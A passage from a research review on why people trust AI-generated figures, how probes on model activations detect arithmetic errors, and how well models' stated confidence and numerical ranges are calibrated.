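With the ordinary guidance, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no real difference, but replacing the guidance with the chatbot cut the share to 37%. The researchers planted no wrong numbers, so those did not cause the drop. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance. Even among those who opened it and asked at least one follow-up question, only 40% chose the right account. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's larger blocks of text may have been harder to use.

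Despite these results, people who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. A company that judged its assistant by such answers would have concluded the assistant was working.

### Why a calculation may get extra trust

People seem to trust a model more when the question involves calculation. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 450 participants and puts the increase in reliance at about 10%. In the experiment on subject matter, participants saw questions on mathematics, algebra, philosophy, religion and law, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I believe it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero.

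The table averages the results by type of subject.

| Opening words | Relied on the AI in mathematics and algebra | Relied on the AI in philosophy, religion and law |
|---|---|---|
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 89% | 85% |
| Moderately sure ("I believe it's") | 59% | 51% |
| Unsure ("It could be") | 13% | 7% |

The differences are modest. Zhou and colleagues never showed participants the answers, so the experiment measures what people expect of an AI in mathematics, not how they react to a particular figure. The researchers suggest that people think of AI as a machine that is good at calculating. Participants may also have doubted that they could settle an algebra question by looking it up.

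Ibrahim and colleagues point out that losing the habit of mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are so reliable, but that language models are not yet as reliable. They also argue that users mistake a polished style for reliability.

A precise figure may strengthen both effects. People rarely guess to the penny, so £1,378.79 looks calculated, while "about £1,400" sounds like an estimate. Here the rounded figure is closer to the correct payment of £1,403.02. None of these experiments compared a precise figure with a rounded one, so the effect of precision is a plausible guess.

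### How careful users behave

To find out what people do as they accept or catch errors, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people. The participants worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had loaded with plausible mistakes. They had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

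- Rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The model gave a wrong ranking and defended it.
- Summarise a 700-word scientific article. The model's version contained 11 altered details.
- Plan a trip to Copenhagen. The model had 20 errors to give out, including wrong admission prices and places that were not in the city.

For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the model than without it.

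People who let more errors through in the trip task tended to copy and paste unedited text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful people pasted one to three times and sometimes changed the text afterwards. They also spent time reading the task before they turned to the model. In the ranking task, careful people read the model's answer once and then finished the ranking themselves, while people who relied heavily on the model went back to its answer for every item.

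Some people hesitated and questioned the model, then adopted its wrong answer. The researchers had told the model to stand by its errors, so asking it again could not help people catch them. A user who doubts an admission price would need to check the museum's website.

These patterns don't prove that copying causes overreliance. People who paste in more of the model's text will, almost by definition, carry over more of its errors, and a short itinerary will score well because it leaves things out. The trip score also combines wrong prices with invented places, so it doesn't show whether people are better at catching one than the other.

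### Programmers and engineers who were looking for errors

Technical users have more knowledge to check with, and in several studies their only task was to find errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code stating something that should be true at that point in a program. For example, a loan program might assert that the payments add up to at least the amount borrowed. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as tossing a coin, and they were similarly confident in both cases.

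In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students analysed a calculation by ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, about how efficiently a circuit draws power. Eleven students found all three errors in it, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. On average, they found 56% of the errors. The work counted towards their marks and they knew they were looking for mistakes, so an engineer who just wants an answer would probably find fewer.

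One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's answer and got the same wrong result. Users can catch slips by doing the calculation themselves, but this can't catch a conceptual error that they and the model both make.

People may miss errors because they don't look for them or because they can't recognise them. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tried to isolate the second cause by encouraging business users to distrust an AI's data analyses and rewarding them for doing so. The users judged plain-language explanations of the code. The researchers concluded that other formats may be more reliable to check, and pointed to earlier work in which splitting a spreadsheet calculation into helper columns made errors easier to diagnose.

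In everyday work, few programmers check AI-written code closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, found that 25% thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases, though the survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits.

The most popular check, at 73%, was to run the code and look at the output. This works well when an error makes the output look odd. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 22 professional analysts began by checking what the AI had done and, when something looked off, considered whether the result made sense. A loan payment that is £24 too low doesn't look off, so it is unlikely to prompt that second check.

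The right check also depends on the error. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers planted errors in four of ten statements about a dataset. Some misreported a result that the code had calculated correctly. Others came from code that had left out a filter, as if a user had asked for the average rent of two-bedroom flats and received the average for all flats. Running the code again would expose a misreported result, but code with a missing filter would produce the same wrong number again.

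### Whether checking is worth the effort

To avoid relying on a wrong number, a user has to suspect it, check it and then act on what the check shows. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates these steps in a review of research relevant to advisers that a company or public body provides. All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. A study that examines only reliance can't show whether someone who accepted a wrong number never doubted it or doubted it but didn't check.

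It can be sensible not to check a number when little money is at stake. In the fund experiment, participants earned about 32p a minute on average. At the average rate of growth, choosing the wrong fund cost someone investing 45 units per period about 4p, and someone investing 100 units about 6p, so a minute spent comparing the fees was worth more than it could save. For the £240,000 loan, a minute with a repayment calculator could reveal a shortfall of £24.23 a month, so checking is worthwhile even if the figure is probably right.

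The table shows how little most participants had at stake.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | What participants stood to gain by being right |
|---|---|---|
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | Nothing extra; they earned £10 an hour |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Scripted text from a language model | Nothing for their own savings; the saver was invented |
| Zhou and colleagues | Phrases from nine models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Points that did not affect their pay |
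| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 with planted errors | Nothing extra; they earned $25, less if they did not take the work seriously |
| *VArsity* | ChatGPT o1 | Course marks |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Step 3.5 Flash, or wrong replies written in advance | 10 cents a question in some groups |
| Greubel and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | A few pence |

When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, participants consulted the AI slightly less often, and their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. But people with the same incentive and no AI got 33% right. Shaw and Nave likewise found that bonuses and feedback did not remove the harm from faulty advice. People might well be more careful with their own mortgage, and these sums are too small to show how they behave when thousands of pounds are at stake.

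Real cases show that people sometimes act on wrong advice, but not how often they do. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Do results from older models still apply?

Many of these experiments used errors that the researchers had chosen, so the results depend more on the people than on the model's ability. There is little reason to expect users to be more suspicious of a newer model that writes just as fluently. In the investment study, however, Llama-3.1 8B made its own mistakes. It correctly identified only about half of the risk-taking investor's preferences, compared with 89% for a human expert. A current model would probably do better. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models often answered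 their film questions correctly, though all three failed the hardest one.

More accurate models reduce the harm even if users are no more careful. If users follow 80% of wrong answers, a model that is wrong 20% of the time misleads them on 16% of questions, and one that is wrong 5% of the time misleads them on 4%.

But rarer errors are also harder to pick out. The programmers who judged assertions rejected 26% of the correct ones as well as 49% of the incorrect ones. If only 5% of the assertions had been wrong, about ten of every eleven they rejected would have been correct.

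## Does a model carry an internal signal that its number is wrong?

A model often carries an internal signal that its number is wrong. From a small model's activations, researchers can predict with over 90% accuracy whether its answer to a three-digit sum will be correct, in a sample where about half the answers are wrong. The signal is less reliable for long calculations and largely untested for multiplication errors like the one in the loan example. Models also seldom mention it in their output.

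### Hidden states and probes

A hidden state is the list of activations that a model holds for one token at one layer. In most of the models below, the list is 2,000 to 4,000 numbers long. To find out whether it contains information about errors, researchers record hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the label. Many use logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

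p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it. Training changes the probe but not the model.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company can therefore run one on its own model, and anyone can run one on an open model, but a borrower using a commercial chatbot can't.

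### An error alarm for addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, built an error detector for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave the model sums such as 652 + 185 and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. They looked only at the hundreds digit, which was wrong in all but one of the model's 3,329 errors on about 320,000 sums.

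One probe predicted the digit that the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct digit. For 652 + 185, the correct first digit is 8. If the first probe gives 7 and the second gives 8, the disagreement sets off the alarm.

Each probe was right over 90% of the time in the model's last layers. The researchers tried five versions of an error detector that predicts whether the model's digit is correct, including a single network trained directly on right and wrong answers. Most versions were over 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%.

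The alarm also worked inside word problems. In one, the model added up four amounts of flour and answered 2,745 pounds instead of 2,645. When the model wrote each step as an equation, the alarms were 80% to 90% accurate. Alarms trained only on bare sums reached about 85%, which suggests that the signal is similar in both settings. When the model wrote its working in ordinary prose, the best alarm was 72% accurate.

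These figures come from samples in which about half the answers were wrong, but in normal use Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. Suppose an alarm is 95% accurate on both right and wrong sums. Out of 10,000 sums, it catches 95 of the 100 wrong ones but also goes off on 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so 84% of the sums that set it off are right. A warning may still be justified, because if an error is nine times as harmful as a needless warning, it is worth warning whenever an answer is less than 90% likely to be right.

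Sun and colleagues also used the alarm to make the model try again. In a sample of 685 steps, about half of them wrong, the alarm flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones, so it must have missed many errors. After each flagged step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. The best messages fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and made none of the 22 right answers wrong. On these results, the alarm would be more useful for triggering a warning or a calculator than a second attempt.

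### Does the model "know" the right answer?

The probe for the correct digit worked even when the model was about to write a wrong one. The probe might have found the two numbers in the hidden state and learned to add them itself, so this result doesn't show that the model had computed the correct answer.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5 of the model's 26, probes could recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could recover the correct result reliably only in much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available. The model's own processing must therefore supply much of the result.

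The researchers prefer a more cautious reading, in which the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the result and the probe learns to clean it up. Wen and colleagues' work on carries fits this reading. They found that hidden states for correct digits form dense clusters, while those for wrong digits mostly lie in the gaps between neighbouring clusters. A state halfway between 6 and 7 shows that the digit is a close call, which is enough for a warning even though it doesn't settle which digit is right.

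Even a clear signal may have no effect on what the model writes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could find information about correctness even at positions where altering the activations had no effect. A probe may also measure something other than the property it was trained to detect. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a probe trained to separate sound from unsound reasoning was about 89% accurate, but its accuracy was below 50% on unsound reasoning that ended in a right answer.

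The addition experiments are also narrow. They mainly used one small model and one digit of the sum, although Sun and colleagues got similar results with subtraction, numbers of up to five digits and a second small model, Phi-3.

### Longer calculations and reasoning models

Most of the numbers people ask for, such as a loan payment, take several steps to work out. Yuan, Su and colleagues trained probes on nine models' written solutions to difficult maths problems (*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues studied two reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026). Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues took their readings before the model had written anything (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026). Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk planted errors in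 the working of multi-step problems, some involving percentages and compound interest (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026).

| Source | Model | What the probe predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Whether the finished answer was wrong | 0.95 |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | Whether the finished answer was wrong | 0.85 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | Whether the finished answer was right | 0.81 |
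| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | Whether the coming answer would be right | 0.78 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | Whether the coming answer would be right | 0.64 |
| Goel and colleagues | Five small models or modes | Whether the working contained a planted error | above 0.98 |
| Goel and colleagues | Five small models or modes | Whether that error would spoil the final answer | 0.47 to 0.53 |

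The 0.95 is the best result of its kind. Three other standard models that Yuan and colleagues tested on fresh problems scored between 0.72 and 0.81. A 72-billion-parameter model reached 0.98, but only in cross-validation on 100 problems, so the evidence that the signal gets stronger with model size is weak.

Some of these probes may detect a hard question rather than a wrong number. A reading taken before the answer begins can show how likely the model is to succeed, but not whether a particular attempt went wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe picked up something about the attempt itself. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.45). With the reasoning model there was no clear difference,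 though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

The text of the answer may also contain much of the information the probe finds. Yuan and colleagues report that a probe on the first step of the working scored 0.79, while a simple classifier that used only the words scored 0.59. But Subhnil and colleagues built a stronger text classifier from features such as how often the model backtracked or checked its work. It scored 0.77 on the 8B model, close to the probe's 0.81. A company could therefore build a fairly good error detector for a reasoning model without using its activations.

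A good warning identifies the doubtful step, but the results on finding that step are discouraging. Subhnil and colleagues restarted each failed solution from many points to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the working. In 81% of the failures caused by such a step, their main probe also gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these failures but also cause more false alarms. Locating the error is easier in plain addition, because an alarm like the one for Gemma can run at every equals sign.

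The probes of Goel and colleagues detected planted errors, even of kinds missing from their training, such as a result ten times too big. But they could not predict whether the model would carry the error into its final answer or recover from it. That failure to predict is less certain because the models without a reasoning mode got only 23% to 31% of the problems right even with no planted error, which left few right answers for an error to spoil. None of those models hedged in any of its 258 test answers.

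A planted error also differs from the model's own mistake because it may not match the numbers around it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that small models check arithmetic partly with components that test whether numbers match on the surface. It hypothesizes that this check will work less well when the same wrong number appears twice. For example, if a loan calculation wrongly gives 3.64 for the compounding and uses 3.64 again on the next line, the two numbers match, so the check may miss the error.

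Yuan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal can detect a model's errors but can't correct them. Shifting hidden states away from the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by four percentage points at most. Making the model retry every problem lowered accuracy by three points. When they blended in hidden states from a correct attempt in equal parts, the smaller model's accuracy fell to zero.

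### Multiplication and recalled facts

Compounding is repeated multiplication, and multiplication errors look different from addition errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. In Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits differed from the right digit by an even number, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The errors did not cluster around borderline carries, as they do in addition. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show the even-number pattern. Bolton and colleagues did not train probes, so it is unknown whether an alarm for multiplication would work, but their results are a reason not to assume that an alarm built for addition would catch an error in compounding.

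Recalled numbers may need yet another kind of alarm. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using readings taken before the model answered. The probes helped predict whether a model would get a well-known person's birth year right, and also worked on simple sums. On school maths word problems, they did little better than chance in models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) likewise found that signals of coming maths errors carried over between types of problem but, for most models, not between datasets. A company would have to test an alarm on the kinds of number its users ask for.

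### Accuracy and stated confidence are separate signals

If the activations contain a usable signal, a model could in principle draw on it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a link between such a signal and stated confidence in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They had the models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they answered it correctly. They then trained one probe to predict that accuracy and another to predict the confidence the models stated when asked to rate themselves without solving the problem. On new questions, the probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

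The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. On its own, this is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. So Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The two sets of directions were still somewhat related, since the strongest correlation found between them was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers.

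The relationship reversed when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. On a different measure of the two directions, their similarity was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for both. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took their readings before the model had written either.

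The researchers then used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each question, and pushed the activations along the stated-confidence direction far enough that the model's rating should match the target. On maths problems, expected calibration error fell from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that the direction controls the stated rating. But the method averages 50 ratings per question, and it estimates how often the model can solve a problem, not whether the payment on the screen is right.

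Two other studies also separate the signals. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of components that raise it whether or not the answer is right. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations predicted stated confidence and a calibrated measure of confidence largely independently. However, the model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so linking stated confidence more closely to them would have given users little information about whether an answer was right.

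### What this means for training

Miao and Ungar argue that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model already has. If so, training a model to warn partly means connecting its words to an existing signal, which should be easier than teaching it to recognise errors from scratch. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) offers some support. Training Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence cut the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 52 percentage points to under 5. The study found that the training mainly sharpened the late stage at which hidden states turn into stated confidence.

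If a model's activations don't indicate that a step is doubtful, a model trained to warn about that step will have to guess or warn about every calculation of that type, however well the warning is worded. A calculator is the better remedy for those calculations.

The choice of training examples matters too. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard students found a set of competition problems with how often models solved them. Probes predicted the students' difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success with only 0.40 to 0.64. If trainers attach warnings to the questions that people find hard, the model can easily learn to predict human difficulty, which may not match its own errors. Trainers should take examples from the model's own right and wrong answers, and collect them again when the model changes.

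## Can a model's stated confidence or range be believed?

A model's stated confidence or range can't be taken at face value. In tests from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100% certain, and its 90% ranges contained the true figure 79% of the time. Stated confidence is still somewhat informative, especially if the model has worked through the question first. For numerical answers, ranges are more suitable than stated confidence, and a company can correct them with a simple statistical method if it has enough past questions with known answers.

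### Two ways to get a percentage

Researchers usually get verbalized confidence by asking the model for it. They often prompt the model to give its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. Some researchers instead show the model its finished answer and ask for a rating in a separate step. Either way, the model generates the rating as text, token by token, like the rest of its reply.

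Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Suppose the answer is "£1,378.79", and the model gave 40% to "378", 10% to "79" and 100% to each of the other four tokens. The whole figure then has a probability of 4%. The product is nearly always low for long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.04^(1/6), or 58%. Neither percentage is the chance that the payment is right. The 4% covers only that exact string, and much of the remaining probability may be spread over £1,378.80 and £1,379, which a borrower would treat as the same answer.

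Studies disagree about which kind of confidence is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows one reason why. Kim and Kang collected answers and stated confidences from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of short factual questions. They kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probabilities. In one version that text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had produced the answer.

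| Confidence signal | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probabilities after the original prompt | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the first reading of the token probabilities and a lower one than the second, although the answers are the same. The two averages for calibration error are similar, but results for individual pairs of model and question set changed a lot. Across the 20 pairs, the gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304, and changing the prompt text moved it by an average of 0.287, nearly as large as the gap itself. In 8 pairs, the change reversed which signal was better calibrated. Average token confidence also rose from 15% to 73%, so a company that set its warning cut-off under one prompt and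 used it under the other would warn far too often or far too rarely.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. On average, a correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer got the higher rating in 22% of pairs and tied in 46%. Answers taken from a different question averaged only 18% confidence, so the models could reject obviously wrong answers. But rewriting a correct answer in its more usual form raised confidence by 11 points. None of these tests involved calculations, but a payment of £1,378.79 is a plausible wrong answer, the kind that the models often rated at least as highly as the correct one.

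### A few favourite percentages

Models also use only a small part of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a rating of 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. A rule that warns users when stated confidence is below 90 would miss all the errors in the other 15%.

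The models still gave round numbers when Dai and Wang changed the scale to an unusual one, such as 0 to 73. A scale of 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89 on a measure of how much of the available information about correctness the ratings captured, where 1 is all of it.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini's accuracy when it gives a rating of 100 is 79%, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78%, which would make its most common rating nearly useless. Yet Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for the same ratings, which is fairly good. The finding that ratings bunch together is more secure than any estimate of how good one model's ratings are.

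### Confidence as willingness to commit

A high confidence rating may mean that the model is ready to stick with its answer, whether or not the evidence for it is good. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having a model answer a question and rate its confidence, without being told that a second step would follow. The model was later shown its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran could then measure how well the original rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

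The rating predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Token probabilities showed no such gap. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

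The gap could arise even if the ratings are honest estimates of correctness. If a model withholds every answer that it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they are often wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So the ratings contain information about the model's behaviour that is unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Similarly, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four of its models, although it was worse than token-based confidence at identifying right answers.

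Kumaran's test depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. They are a worse measure for models that reason before answering, because the uncertainty is spread across the reasoning. In four of seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probabilities did. The gap between choice and correctness was just as large in these models, but the case against the innocent explanation is weaker.

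The ratings carry some information, because the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination. But a borrower who reads "95% sure" beside £1,378.79 learns mainly that the model would give the same figure if asked again.

### Confidence after working through the question

A model's confidence ratings improve when it has explored other answers first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) put 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and controlled how long it could reason. When it had to answer at once, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.56). With the longest reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.88.

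| Questions | Reasoning | Right answers | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (134) | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics (134) | About 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |
| Facts (126) | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts (126) | About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed how many answers the model got right, but it made the confidence ratings much more informative. When asked where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born, for example, the model might consider Cambridge, then London, then Cambridge again, and give a confidence of 80%. A second model that read only the reasoning could predict much the same confidence, which suggests that the percentage largely reflects how much the reasoning wavered.

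Asking a question ten times and measuring how much the answers vary gives the same information without any reasoning. Podolak and Verma used semantic entropy, which groups answers that mean the same and computes −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share. If all ten replies give a payment of £1,403.02, the entropy is 0. If seven give that payment and the other three each give a different one, it is 1.36. On the mathematics questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.86, better than stated confidence after 200 tokens of reasoning. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as assuming a 30-year loan in all ten replies.

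Probes can read signs of a coming error from other models' activations before those models answer, so Podolak and Verma go too far in concluding that the model they tested has no hidden confidence to report until it explores possible answers. Their experiment shows that this model did not put such a signal into words unprompted. They also tested only one model, which is now old. Still, a developer who wants a percentage has good reason to ask for it after the model has worked through the problem.

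Little of this research examines numerical answers separately. Podolak and Verma do report mathematics by itself, but Dai and Wang's main results average 1,319 school maths problems with two other question sets, and Kumaran's question sets mix many subjects. The reliability of a confidence percentage beside an everyday financial figure therefore has to be inferred mostly from other kinds of question.

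### How to score a range

If a model gives £1,000 as the cost of a roof repair, with 80% confidence, the reader can't tell whether £1,050 would count as right. If it gives a range of £900 to £1,100 with 90% confidence, the reader knows how far off the estimate may be and how often such ranges should miss the actual cost.

The simplest test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. For 90% ranges it should be 90%. But a model could reach 90% coverage by answering nine questions in ten with "between nothing and a trillion pounds" and the tenth with nonsense, so a good score must also reward narrow ranges. The Winkler interval score, named after the statistician who proposed it in 1972, does both:

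score = (U − L) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside the range

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits, and α is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. Suppose the repair costs £1,150. The range from £900 to £1,100 is £200 wide and misses by £50, so it scores 200 + 20 × 50 = 1,200. The range from £800 to £1,200 contains the cost, so it scores only its width, 400. If the repair had cost £1,000, both ranges would have contained it, and the narrow one would have scored 200 and the wide one 400.

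The multiplier 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% range, makes an honest range score best. Raising the upper limit by £1 always adds £1 to the width, but it cuts the penalty by £20 whenever the cost lies above the limit. Raising the limit is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a higher cost is more than one in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should.

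In an average of raw errors, a 10% miss on a national budget would outweigh all the errors on household bills. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the logarithms of the numbers, so that a 10% miss counts the same at any size.

### How often ranges contain the truth

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval, a test made of rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion, or 10^13). Models give their ranges in whole powers of ten. On 500 test questions, ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

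Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty made almost no difference to how often its ranges contained the true answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the prompt specified 90%, 59% when it specified 95% and 64% when it specified 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model answers as if it used only part of its own probability distribution. For each estimate of the number of pennies, it uses a continuous slice of that distribution, at a random position, and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a perfect 99% range within it covers only 0.99 × 65%, or 64%, of the total, and a 90% range covers 59%. Coverage can never exceed 65%, whatever confidence level the prompt requests, which matches the flat results.

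The theory also suggests a remedy. A model that draws on a different slice each time will give different limits, so a developer could ask many times and use the outlying ones. For a 90% range, these would be the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the model's full beliefs if the theory holds, though their experiments tested other corrections. A simpler explanation for the flat coverage is also possible, as these models may have largely ignored the percentage in the prompt.

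FermiEval tested small, cheap models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two studies from April 2026 used stronger ones. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about figures from after the models' training ended, such as the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025. The models could search a collection of older news articles. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of a country's people who have diabetes or the typical salary for a job.

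| Source | Model | Coverage requested | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 62% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% |
| Hobor and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 10% |

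Within each study, newer and larger models do better, but none reaches its target. The very low figures from Hobor and colleagues may be partly due to the wording of their questions, which requested a statistic and "a 95% confidence interval". In a published survey, that phrase describes only the error from interviewing a sample of people, which is often a percentage point or two. A model that imitated such surveys would give a narrow range even if it could detect that its own guess was poor. Poor guesses also contributed. On one set of American health statistics, the models' median answer was 18% when the median true value was 40%.

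Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage was above 80% for most models when the true number was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most of them when it was over 100,000. Models did give wider ranges when their estimates were worse, but not by enough. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, so a user should ask for "a 90% range". Developers could also treat a long search as a warning sign, since coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times, probably because it searched more on the harder questions.

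More reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek's percentages, but it helped less consistently with ranges. On the forecasts, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not raise GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found that extra reasoning widened the ranges on average without improving coverage.

### Why ranges miss

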